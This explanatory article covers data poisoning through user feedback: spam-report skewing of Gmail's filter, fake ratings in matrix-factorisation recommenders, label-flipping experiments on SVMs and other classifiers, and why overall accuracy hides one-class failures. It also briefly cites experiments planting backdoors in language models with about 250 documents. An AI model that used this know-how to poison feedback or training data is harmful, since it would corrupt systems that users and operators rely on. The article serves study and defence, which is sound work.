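# Data poisoning through labels and user feedback in classifiers, recommender systems and content moderation

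## How user feedback becomes training data, and how attacks on it are classified

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The opportunity is most obvious when the data comes from the public. Email providers learn what spam looks like from users who press "Report spam", shops and film services learn what to recommend from star ratings and clicks, and forums use members' complaints to decide which posts to hide. Most of these contributors are strangers to the operator, and some have a reason to lie. For example, a spammer wants the filter to let spam through, and a trader may want a rival's listing to disappear.

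*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Anti-abuse engineers at the large providers learned about the problem by watching what spammers did to their products, and they classify the attacks differently from the researchers.

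### Classifiers, labels and retraining

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. To build one, engineers collect examples, label each one with its correct category, and run an algorithm that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The algorithm works on features, which are measurable properties of an email such as its sender's domain, its words or the number of links.

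A toy spam filter might use only two features, the number of links in a message and the number of times the recipient has written to the sender before. Each message is then a point on a graph. A simple classifier draws a line through the graph, called the decision boundary, and treats everything on one side as spam. Real filters use far more features. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 workshop paper by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, estimates that even a modest email service may have millions of training messages and almost as many features. The boundary is then a surface in a space nobody can draw, but it still separates spam from other mail. In both cases the algorithm learns what spam is only from the labels, so wrong labels can put the boundary in the wrong place.

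A spam filter makes a false positive when it sends a legitimate message to the spam folder, and a false negative when it lets spam into the inbox.

A filter soon becomes outdated if engineers don't retrain it. Taylor and colleagues described how a phishing campaign against one bank's customers can change its source and content by the hour, so the filter has to adapt quickly from a few samples. Providers therefore retrain their filters on new data, much of which comes from users.

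### From one click to the next filter

When a Gmail user presses "Report spam" on spam that got past the filter, the system that Taylor and colleagues describe sends the report to two places.

Google kept a running record of each sender's reputation by counting the spam and nonspam from each source, such as a domain or an IP address (the numerical address of the sending computer). The counts included clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam" as well as the filter's own automatic classifications. The system turned the counts into a score that its other parts could use. If a source's score was very low, its messages went straight to spam. Reputations could change very quickly, so a click could count against the sender's next message before anyone had trained a new model.

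The click also adds the message to the training set as a labelled example. When the learning algorithm next runs, it uses the updated set to recalculate how to combine the features and how much weight to give each, which produces a new boundary. If the new version goes live, it applies to everybody's mail, including mail from senders whom nobody has ever reported.

Users label only the filter's mistakes. They report spam that reached the inbox and occasionally move a good message out of the spam folder, but they do nothing when the filter is right. A learning algorithm needs correct cases too, so engineers must pick some unreported messages and assume that the filter handled them properly. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that this assumption can fail at the start of a new spam campaign. If fewer than half of the recipients report the new spam, most of its copies may enter the training set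 as "legitimate". The spam folder is an even worse source of training messages, because many users hardly ever open it. To limit the problem, Google's engineers used rules of thumb to choose training messages. They also found semi-supervised learning useful, which trains on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones.

This scarcity of labels is probably a large part of why hostile feedback can work. If most people never press either button, a group that presses one all day accounts for a much larger share of the labels than of the users.

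Google's engineers have surely rebuilt most of the system since the 2007 account, but it still depends on users. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, described the filters as machine learning "powered by user feedback" and called that feedback key to the process, alongside signals such as the sender's IP address, domain and authentication. Google has said that Gmail often blocks a new kind of junk mail within minutes of the first copies appearing.

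### How a recommender learns from ratings

A recommender predicts how much a person will like something they have not yet tried. Many use collaborative filtering, which makes the prediction from the recorded behaviour of many users and needs no description of the items. This behaviour is either explicit feedback, such as star ratings and thumbs-ups, or implicit feedback, such as purchases, browsing, searches and mouse movements.

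Matrix factorisation, a standard method of collaborative filtering, became prominent through the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, members of a winning team, gave the basic formula:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{T} p_u$$

The left-hand side is the predicted rating of item *i* by user *u*. On the right, μ is the average of all ratings in the system. The item's tendency, *b_i*, is how far the item usually scores above or below that average, and the user's tendency, *b_u*, is how far the user usually rates above or below it. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to score 0.5 above that, and Joe is a critical viewer who tends to rate 0.3 below it. Before taking Joe's taste into account, the system's estimate is 3.7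 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9.

The last term represents taste. The system gives every item a short list of numbers, *q_i*, and every user a list of the same length, *p_u*, typically with 20 to 100 entries. Each position stands for a quality that the system infers from the ratings, which may be recognisable (such as comedy versus drama) or have no obvious meaning. The item's number measures how much of that quality the item has, and the user's number measures how much the user likes that quality. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two qualities, that *Titanic* has (0.8, 0.5) and Joe has (−0.5, 0.2). The products are −0.4 and 0.1, which add up to −0.3, so the prediction falls from 3.9 to 3.6.

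Nobody types these numbers in. The system finds them by minimising the squared error over all the ratings it has:

$$\sum_{(u,i)} \left(r_{ui} - \mu - b_i - b_u - q_i^{T} p_u\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2 + b_u^2 + b_i^2\right)$$

Here *r_ui* is a rating that a user actually gave. The part after λ penalizes large values, which keeps the model from fitting the quirks of a few ratings too closely. The approach is still in everyday use. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026), for example, starts from the same average and the same two tendencies, then adds the factors.

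Each rating adds one squared error to the sum in the second formula, and the basic model weights an invented user's rating the same as an honest one. False ratings of an item shift *b_i*, which appears in the prediction for every user. They also shift *q_i*, which raises predictions for some users and lowers them for others. Koren and colleagues mentioned "adversarial users that try to tilt the ratings of certain items" and proposed multiplying each squared error by a confidence weight, so that doubtful ratings count for less. This helps only if the operator has some way to tell which ratings are doubtful.

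### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning and evasion both cause a model to give wrong answers, but the attacker acts at different times. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish a training stage, when a model learns, from a deployment stage, when it makes predictions about new inputs. Poisoning happens during training. In evasion, the attacker alters an input until the finished model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself.

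*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey by an anti-abuse researcher at Google, gives an example of evasion from Gmail. A spammer found a way to include a part in a message that Gmail would never display, and filled it with the names of reputable domains so that the filter would classify the message as legitimate. This didn't move the filter's decision boundary or affect mail from other senders. A false label, by contrast, influences every version of the filter trained on data containing it, and can change how the filter classifies messages that the attacker never touched.

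In a system that retrains constantly, the current filter can classify a message on arrival and a later filter can learn from the same message. Whether an attack counts as poisoning therefore depends on which filter the attacker was targeting.

### Two ways of dividing poisoning

Bursztein divided poisoning into two types, based on the abuse that Google's teams were seeing. In model skewing, attackers pollute the training data to shift the boundary between good and bad inputs in their favour. The usual example is spammer groups that reported their own spam to Gmail as "not spam". In feedback weaponisation, attackers abuse a feedback system so that it treats legitimate users or content as bad, as when a group of 4chan users gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings. He listed three motives for weaponisation: taking down competitors, getting revenge and covering one's tracks.

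In practice, skewing usually gets something bad accepted, while weaponisation gets something good rejected. The definition of skewing allows either error, since a boundary can shift in an attacker's favour in either direction, but in every example Bursztein gave, something bad is accepted as good. Weaponisation does not always involve complaints. Bursztein reported "countless cases" in which attackers gave fake approval to legitimate content, either to hide their own traces among it or to get an innocent owner punished for apparently buying likes.

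Bursztein called skewing the most common kind of poisoning that Google observed, but gave no totals, so others cannot check the ranking. His summary is still valuable because he is a practitioner who could see attacks on a very large service, which academic researchers rarely can.

Vassilev and colleagues started from the research literature, and they classify an attack by its goal, by what the attacker can control and by what the attacker knows. For poisoning, the main classes by goal are these:

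- **Availability poisoning** degrades the model on most or all inputs, until it is no longer worth using.
- **Targeted poisoning** changes the model's output for a small number of chosen inputs. A variant called subpopulation poisoning extends this to a whole group of similar inputs.
- **Backdoor poisoning** teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, and then it gives the answer that the attacker chose.

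Availability attacks usually show up in the accuracy figures that operators already monitor. A targeted attack may barely change those figures, and Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". Backdoor attacks require the most from the attacker, who must influence the training data and later supply an input that carries the trigger.

When attacks on user feedback are classified by the attacker's capability, the most important distinction is who controls the labels. An attacker who reports other people's messages controls only the labels, which is pure label flipping. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies training examples and someone else labels them. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence service, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods are used to label it. Some attackers control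 both the examples and the labels. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described spammers who used hijacked webmail accounts to send spam and to vote "not spam" on incoming spam.

Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, a black-box attacker has little or none, and gray-box cases fall in between. People who attack through a feedback button are normally at the black-box end, but much of the laboratory work assumes an attacker who knows far more. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box studies as a test against the worst possible adversary. That seems right, but a success rate from such a study poorly predicts what an outsider with a few hundred accounts could do.

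The two sources also differ on how practical poisoning is. Vassilev and colleagues consider it difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training process, and they list only a few documented cases. Bursztein wrote that Google regularly saw advanced spammer groups attempt it. These accounts can both be true, because outsiders can't easily alter most training sets, but operators deliberately let them contribute data through feedback buttons. The documented cases fit this explanation, since in all of them the operators kept updating the model on outside data.

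### Where the two schemes meet and where they part

| Category from 2018 | Typical case | Nearest class in the 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Model skewing | Spammers mark their own mail "not spam", and the provider retrains the filter on those labels | Targeted poisoning if mainly their own mail benefits; availability poisoning if the filter gets worse in general |
| Feedback weaponisation through training | False reports teach a model that a victim's legitimate content is abusive | Targeted poisoning |
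| Feedback weaponisation through a penalty rule | False reports push a post or an account past a threshold | None |
| Adversarial input | A spammer rewrites a message until the existing filter passes it | Evasion |
| None | An attacker plants examples with a trigger and uses the trigger later | Backdoor poisoning |

Clean-label poisoning has no separate row because the term describes what the attacker controls. A clean-label attack on a malware detector would still count as model skewing in the 2018 scheme if it moved the decision boundary in the attacker's favor.

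The third row is the important one because Bursztein filed feedback weaponisation under data poisoning, yet much of what the term covers involves no training. Discourse, a widely used program for running online forums, is an example. According to its guide to post flags, the software adds up the flags on a post, giving more weight to members with a higher trust level and a better record of accurate flagging. When the total passes a threshold, the software automatically hides the post, however many likes it has. The author can restore the post by editing it, and moderators can review the decision. If a group of members coordinates to flag an innocent post, the rule works as designed but on false information, and no classifier learns anything about posts of that kind.

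Large providers have such rules too. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells bulk senders (around 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts) to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1%. A sender above 0.3% loses access to Google's help with delivery problems and regains it only after seven consecutive days below that level. This rule is a simple threshold, but the page also describes a graduated effect of spam reports on inbox delivery, which could come from a reputation score, a learned filter or both.

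Under the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues, an attack on a threshold of this sort is neither poisoning nor evasion, because the attacker has not touched any training data or disguised an input to fool a model. Their field covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-driven nature of machine learning, which a counter with a limit does not share. "Feedback weaponisation" is still a sound name for the abuse, because it describes what the attacker does with the feedback, regardless of what the system then does with it.

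The two cases can be told apart by how far the harm spreads. A model trained on false reports may start rejecting similar content from people whom nobody reported, and the fault persists until engineers clean the data and retrain the model. If false reports have only triggered a rule, the harm is limited to the reported post or account and lifting the penalty repairs it, though the damage to the victim may be just as great in the meantime.

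Sender reputation falls between these two. False reports against a domain affect its future mail but not other senders' mail, which resembles a penalty. But Taylor and colleagues regarded their reputation score as a simple, continuous form of semi-supervised learning, and they fed it to the rest of the system. An attack on such a score could reasonably be called poisoning of a very small model. For a given incident, knowing which mechanism the false feedback reached matters more than choosing the exact label.

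The same feedback often affects more than one part of a system. A "Report spam" click can lower a sender's reputation immediately and later become a training label. A one-star review can lower a product's displayed average and also enter the factorisation that the shop uses to choose recommendations. A lower average therefore does not show that the recommender learned anything false. Testing for that would require comparing its recommendations with and without the hostile ratings.

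The remedies also differ. Cleaning a training set protects the next model but does not restore an account already suspended under a threshold rule. Bursztein advised operators not to tie penalties directly to feedback, but to first assess whether the reports are authentic and then weigh them together with other signals.

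## How wrong labels move a decision boundary

Label flipping means giving training examples the wrong label, for example marking spam as legitimate. To see its effect, suppose a simple spam filter gives each message one score for how suspicious it looks. The training set holds 100 legitimate messages with an average score of 2 and 100 spam messages with an average score of 8. The learning algorithm puts the decision boundary midway between the two averages, so messages that score above 5 go to the spam folder.

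Someone now relabels 20 spam messages, each scoring 8, as legitimate. The "legitimate" group grows to 120 messages, and its average rises to (100 × 2 + 20 × 8) / 120 = 3. The remaining 80 spam messages still average 8. The midpoint rises from 5 to (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5, so a spam message that scores 5.3 now reaches the inbox.

The attacker never touched the message that scores 5.3. But the shift helps the attacker only if some spam scores between 5 and 5.5. If nearly all of it scores between 7 and 9, the filter still catches it. A related result holds for linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who adds a few crafted examples instead of flipping labels. They proved that linear classifiers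 can withstand this if the classes lie far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can choose from only a small range of permissible examples. They think this largely explains why the same attacks do great damage on some benchmark datasets and little on others.

### The attacker's problem contains the learner's

The effect also depends on which labels the attacker flips. Suppose that 20 of the spam messages score 6, 60 score 8 and 20 score 10, which keeps the average at 8. Relabelling the 20 messages that score 10 moves the boundary to 5.42. Relabelling the 20 that score 6 moves it further, to 5.58, because removing the mildest messages raises the spam group's average from 8 to 8.5. An attacker would have to know how the filter sets its boundary to find out that relabelling the most blatant spam has the smaller effect.

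Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, a paper first published in 2015, wrote the general problem as two nested optimisations. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\max_{z}\; R(f_z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_z=\arg\min_{f}\Big[\Omega(f)+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),z_i\big)\Big],\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[z_i\neq y_i]\le L$$

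Here *x_i* is the features of training example *i*, *y_i* is its true label and *z_i* is its label after the attack. The inner problem, in the middle of the line, is ordinary training, which finds the classifier *f* that minimises the total penalty ℓ for failing to match the labels, plus a term Ω that discourages needlessly complicated boundaries. The constant *C* sets the balance between the two. In the outer problem, the attacker changes at most *L* labels to maximise the resulting classifier's error *R* on correctly labelled data.

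For a targeted attack, the outer goal changes to getting a chosen wrong answer on a chosen input. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even this narrower problem is hard to solve directly, because the attacker's data affects the outcome only through the trained classifier.

Trying every possibility is impractical because there are more than 10²⁷ ways to pick 20 labels out of 200, and each would require training a new classifier. Xiao and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer in reasonable time as the problem grows. Attacks in the research literature therefore use approximations.

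The approximations still have to predict how the classifier will respond to changed labels, which usually requires knowing the learning algorithm, the features and the rest of the training data. An attacker without this knowledge can train a surrogate model on similar data, design the attack against it and hope that the attack also works on the real classifier. Xu and colleagues report that the performance of such attacks on image classifiers drops severely.

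Plain label flipping requires none of this. According to the NIST taxonomy, it is a simple black-box strategy, but it may take a large percentage of poisoned examples to ruin a model's overall performance. An attacker who controls the labels and cares about only a few inputs needs just several examples with the desired wrong label. Spammers who want their own campaign delivered are in roughly this position, so the difficulty of the full optimisation problem should only partly reassure an email provider.

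### Random errors and chosen errors

Honest users mislabel messages too, by accident or because they disagree about what counts as spam. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* why accidental errors do far less harm than errors an attacker chooses.

Suppose every label has the same chance η of being wrong, whatever the message, and η is below one half. Take a classifier whose true error rate is *R*. It can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is right, with probability (1 − η)*R*, or the classifier is right and the label is wrong, with probability η(1 − *R*). Adding the two gives its expected rate of disagreement with the noisy labels:

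$$R_{\text{noisy}}=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,R$$

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a classifier with a lower true error also disagrees with the labels less often. For example, if 20% of labels are wrong, a classifier with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23% of all labels, and one with a true error of 15% disagrees with 29%. A learning algorithm that picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements still picks the better one.

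But the difference between the two has shrunk from ten percentage points to six, so the algorithm needs more examples to detect it. In the guarantee Diochnos presents, the required number grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Compared with training on correct labels, the algorithm needs about 2.8 times as many examples when 20% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

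The averaging filter behaves similarly. If the 20 errors are split evenly, with ten spam messages labelled legitimate and ten legitimate messages labelled spam, the averages become 2.6 and 7.4 and the midpoint stays at 5. The boundary moved in the original example because all the errors went in one direction.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can mislead a learner that would tolerate the same number of random errors. Diochnos gives the example of a learner that sorts inputs into groups and assigns each group the majority label of its training examples. With invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 training examples and an attacker picks groups that together hold 1,000 of them. Flipping just over half of the labels in each of those groups takes a little more than 500 flips, about 5% of the data, and makes the learner get all of those groups wrong, for an error rate of 10%. If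 the same number of errors were spread at random, about one label in 20 would be wrong in each group, so the majorities would hold and the learner would make no mistakes. Diochnos proves that the attack works for one particular family of functions, given enough training data, so this doubling does not apply to every classifier.

The same work also shows that the attacker's power comes from choosing where the errors fall. If an adversary can tamper only with examples picked by chance, but can decide whether to flip each label, they do no more harm than random error to a learner that minimises disagreements, because every label they leave alone makes the data cleaner. Someone who presses "Not spam" does choose where the errors fall, but only among the messages that arrive in their own mailbox.

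### The experiments on support vector machines

Much of the early evidence on chosen errors comes from support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between two classes. The boundary's position depends only on the examples at the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side, so one misplaced example can move the boundary substantially.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, tested how much damage a single extra training example could do. They trained SVMs to tell two digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0), using 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label and added it to the training set. They altered its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the errors on 500 other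 images, recomputing the SVM after each step. In the runs they present in detail, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

The added image began each run as an unaltered digit with a wrong label, and at that stage it did much less harm than the final version. The alterations made it look more like the digit on its false label. For instance, a 7 labelled as a 1 gained a straighter lower stroke. Results varied a lot between runs, and Biggio and colleagues attributed this variation to the small samples.

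This attacker had two advantages over an ordinary user. The attacker knew all the training data, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues called generally unrealistic but defended as a worst case. The attacker could also change the image itself, whereas a person reporting other people's mail controls only the label.

Xiao and colleagues restricted the attacker to changing labels. They had feedback systems in mind, such as a collaborative spam filter that protects the attacker's own account. They devised four ways to approximate the attacker's best set of label flips, one of which gradually built up clusters of labels that did more harm together. For comparison, they also flipped labels at random, flipped those nearest the boundary and flipped those farthest from it.

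Their first tests used artificial data and flipped 20 of 200 training labels, the same proportion as in the averaging filter. In one case, where the SVM could draw a curved boundary, the worst set of flips raised the error rate from 2.5% to 21.75%. They then used five real datasets, with 500 training and 500 test examples from each. When they flipped 20% of the labels, their four methods produced error rates of almost 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin if the classes are equally common. The simple strategies, including random flipping, hardly reached 30%.

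Curved boundaries did not protect SVMs from flipped labels, and sometimes increased the damage, because well-placed flips could bend them. Flipping the examples farthest from the boundary worked rather well against linear SVMs but poorly against curved ones. In the averaging filter, flipping the mildest spam worked better. An attacker who does not know which algorithm the operator uses could easily waste most of the flips.

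The attacker in these tests again knew everything about the system, so the usual caution about white-box studies applies. Xiao and colleagues left the study of attackers with limited knowledge to later work.

### Recent measurements of flipped labels

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured the plainer threat of random flips. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing images in the same format, with 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each. They compared two linear models, logistic regression and a linear SVM, with a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their answers. In each trial they picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was as follows:

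| Dataset | Model | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
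| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

The linear models lost up to seven percentage points, while the forest never lost as much as one. The linear models lost this much despite the formula for random errors, probably because the formula describes a learner that has plenty of data and only counts disagreements. Logistic regression and the SVM minimise a penalty that grows the farther an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a badly misplaced label strongly influences the single boundary used for all the examples. In a forest, a wrong label mostly affects a small region of some of the trees, and the other trees can outvote them.

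Small differences in the table mean little because Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed. For example, the forest's accuracy on clothing was higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%, which is surely due to chance. Khan and Abusaqer caution against calling random forests robust to poisoning in general. In the same study, a backdoor attack on the forest trained on MNIST succeeded on every test image that carried the trigger.

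Harm doesn't always grow steadily with the number of flipped labels. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, that detect attacks on computer networks. Both have learned from many other tables of data, and they classify new rows by consulting 2,000 labelled examples supplied at the time of use. The attack corrupts those examples and leaves the trained model unchanged, but their labels guide classification as training labels would. When the researchers relabelled malicious traffic as benign at rates of 5% and 10%, both models stayed above 99% accuracy on one widely used dataset. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 still scored 98.9%, but TabICL fell to 88.2%, with large differences between the five trials.

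Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) report a sharper jump in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*. They trained a very small classifier, designed for a quantum computer, to recognise attempts to overwhelm a website with traffic. Relabelling 5% or 10% of the attack examples as benign had no measurable effect, and the classifier still caught every attack in the test set. At 15%, it missed 38.7% of them. All five training runs at that rate reached nearly the same reduced accuracy, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

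The classifier is unusual, so its result doesn't establish 15% as a general threshold. But the simpler examples give reason to expect a jump of this kind. A boundary can move through an empty gap between two classes without causing any errors, then misclassify many points when it reaches a dense cluster. Similarly, a learner that follows the majority label gives the right answer until more than half the labels are wrong. An operator who sees no harm from a few wrong labels therefore can't assume that twice as many would also be harmless.

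The percentages in such studies also need careful reading, because they may not be shares of the whole dataset. Ajmal and colleagues counted flips as a share of the attack examples only, so their 15% came to 170 labels, or 8.5% of the 2,000 examples in the set.

### Why overall accuracy can hide the failure of one class

The choice of denominator matters even more in *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), which studies a neural network that identifies vehicles by their sound at road junctions. The dataset has about 9,600 recordings in six classes. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset. The network trained on these labels classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, averaged over three runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before the attack.

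A short derivation shows why overall accuracy is such a poor alarm here. Overall accuracy *A* is the average of the accuracies for each class, weighted by how common each class is in the test data:

$$A=\sum_k \beta_k\,a_k$$

Here β_k is the share of class *k* and *a_k* is the fraction of that class that the model gets right. Suppose an attack lowers the accuracy for one class *t* from *a_t* to *a′_t* and leaves the other classes as they were. All the other terms cancel, so the loss in overall accuracy is:

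$$A-A'=\beta_t\,(a_t-a'_t)\le\beta_t$$

The inequality holds because accuracy cannot be higher than 1 or lower than 0. If trucks are 2.7% of the test data, a model that goes from recognising every truck to recognising none loses at most 2.7 percentage points of overall accuracy. Similarly, if phishing messages that imitate one small bank make up 0.1% of the test mail, a spam filter could start letting all of them through and lose at most 0.1 percentage points.

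The bound limits the drop in overall accuracy but doesn't show that the drop would go unnoticed, so Dahme goes too far in concluding that such attacks are "provably invisible" to anyone who watches only overall accuracy. Whether anyone notices a small drop depends on the number of test examples and how much accuracy varies between training runs without poisoning. The bound also covers only harm confined to one class, so the total loss can be larger if the false labels damage other classes too.

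There are reasons to be cautious about the experiment. Dahme estimates that the training set held only about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips corrupted roughly 26% of that class. The headline figure of 0.5% greatly understates the effect on the truck labels. Dahme also reports 192 flipped truck labels in the largest trial, more than the estimated total, so at least one of these counts must be wrong. The percentages also suggest that the test set contained only about 39 trucks.

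The unchanged accuracy is puzzling too. If the original network had recognised nearly all trucks, losing almost all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either improvements elsewhere offset the loss, or the original network was already bad at recognising trucks. The second possibility is plausible, since a program that answered "car" every time would have scored 84.4%. Dahme reports that the clean network mistook almost no trucks for cars, but not how many trucks it identified correctly. The derivation doesn't depend on any of this, but the experiment is weak evidence for how easily an attacker could make a network that recognises a class well stop recognising it.

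The remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each class, usually with a confusion matrix, a table that shows how many examples of each true class the model put in each category. A row with nearly every truck in the "car" column would be hard to miss. Dahme lists this check among the controls that catch label flipping.

Per-class tests work only if the test labels are correct. If an operator takes test examples from the same stream of user reports as the training data, the same attackers can mislabel both, and the model will appear to do well when its predictions match their false labels. Ajmal and colleagues built this problem into their experiment by flipping labels before setting aside the data for choosing between models. An email provider would need a separate set of messages labelled by people it trusts.

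The classes must also be narrow enough to reveal a change in a small group. One spam campaign that had begun to slip through would barely change the overall figures for "spam" and "legitimate", because it might be a tiny part of all spam. Operators can break the results down by type of fraud, language, sender or age of account, but each division leaves fewer test examples. With only 39 trucks in a test set, a single mistake changes the result for trucks by more than two percentage points. No set of tests can cover every group that an attacker might choose, which is partly why operators also use data cleaning and certificates.

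### How far small benchmarks carry over to working systems

Most of these experiments used a few hundred or a few thousand examples, while an email provider trains on millions. In the averaging filter, only the share of wrong labels matters, so flipping 20 labels among 200 messages has the same effect as flipping 200,000 among two million. If real filters always worked this way, a group with a few hundred accounts would barely move their decision boundaries.

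But the relevant share is often the share of labels for a particular kind of example. The 48 truck labels were a tiny part of the whole dataset but a quarter of the network's training data on trucks. A new type of spam may have very few labels at first, so a small group of attackers could supply a large part of them. For some attacks, the share hardly matters. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites experiments in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Those experiments tested backdoors rather than flipped labels, but they suggest that a larger dataset does not always dilute the poison.

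An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues repeated a known targeted attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their attacker had full knowledge of the model and altered 1% of the training images, all of them correctly labelled. Across 900 combinations of target photograph and desired wrong answer, the attack succeeded 78.9% of the time on average. It succeeded in every trial for 58.7% of the combinations, and in fewer than 40% of trials for another 17.4%. Photographs that the clean model classified correctly throughout its training were generally harder to attack. In a spam filter, borderline messages would probably be the easiest to get through and blatant ones the hardest, although none of these studies tested this on email.

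Deployed systems contain steps that the benchmarks leave out, and some of these can magnify the effect of wrong labels. For example, engineers sometimes save computing time by training on only the most informative examples, which they often identify by looking for those that a preliminary model gets badly wrong. This method readily selects mislabelled examples. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, flipped 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and then trained on a quarter of the images. Accuracy was 81.8% when that quarter was chosen at random, but 27.5% when it consisted of the images that a popular difficulty score ranked as hardest. The score also failed in a test with real mistakes by human labellers.

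The same could happen to a provider that prioritizes user reports that contradict its current filter. Honest reports of this kind are valuable because they show where the filter is wrong, but a hostile group would submit the same kind of report. It is not publicly known whether any large provider selects data this way.

The benchmarks show that deliberately chosen label errors can do much more damage than random ones, and that the damage can be confined to one class. They don't provide a reliable estimate of how many false reports would shift a particular commercial filter. That number depends on the algorithm, how the operator selects training examples, and how many labels honest users have given to similar messages. It also depends on time, because a live filter retrains repeatedly on what its users submit, whereas these experiments trained each model on one fixed dataset.

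## Skewing a classifier that is retrained on incoming data

Users' responses to a live spam filter's decisions help train its next version. Network monitoring tools are similarly retrained on data from traffic sensors. Attackers who can feed data into such a system can skew its model over many rounds of retraining.

### How small shifts add up

In the averaging filter from the last section, 20 false labels moved the boundary from 5 to 5.5. Suppose 20 new spam messages arrive, each with a score of 5.3. The filter delivers them to the inbox, and nobody reports them. If the provider treats unreported mail as legitimate, all 20 enter the training set with the wrong label. Leaving other new mail aside, the "legitimate" group now has 140 messages with an average score of 3.33, so the boundary moves to (3.33 + 8) / 2, or about 5.66, even though the attacker filed no false reports in this round.

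Honest users can reverse the drift in the classifier's boundary by reporting the new spam. The drift continues only if wrong labels arrive faster than honest users correct them.

Attackers can also poison the training data gradually. Each batch shifts the model slightly, so that it accepts somewhat more extreme data as normal in the next round. Operators may not notice, because legitimate mail and traffic also change from week to week.

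### Attempts on Gmail and a malware-sharing service

The best-known attempts to skew a working classifier were aimed at Gmail. Bursztein wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He did not disclose how many accounts took part, how many reports they filed, how Google recognised the attempts or whether any of them changed what the filter let through. Since he worked on Google's anti-abuse systems, there is little reason to doubt that the attempts took place, but he gave no evidence that they worked.

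Vassilev and colleagues describe what seem to be the same attacks differently. They date them to about the time of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it had learned from Twitter users for less than a day. They write that attackers sent millions of emails to poison the Gmail classifier, "enabling them to send other malicious emails without being detected". This suggests that the attacks succeeded, but the phrase may only describe what the attackers wanted. Bursztein's account is closer to the source, so the success of these attacks remains unproven.

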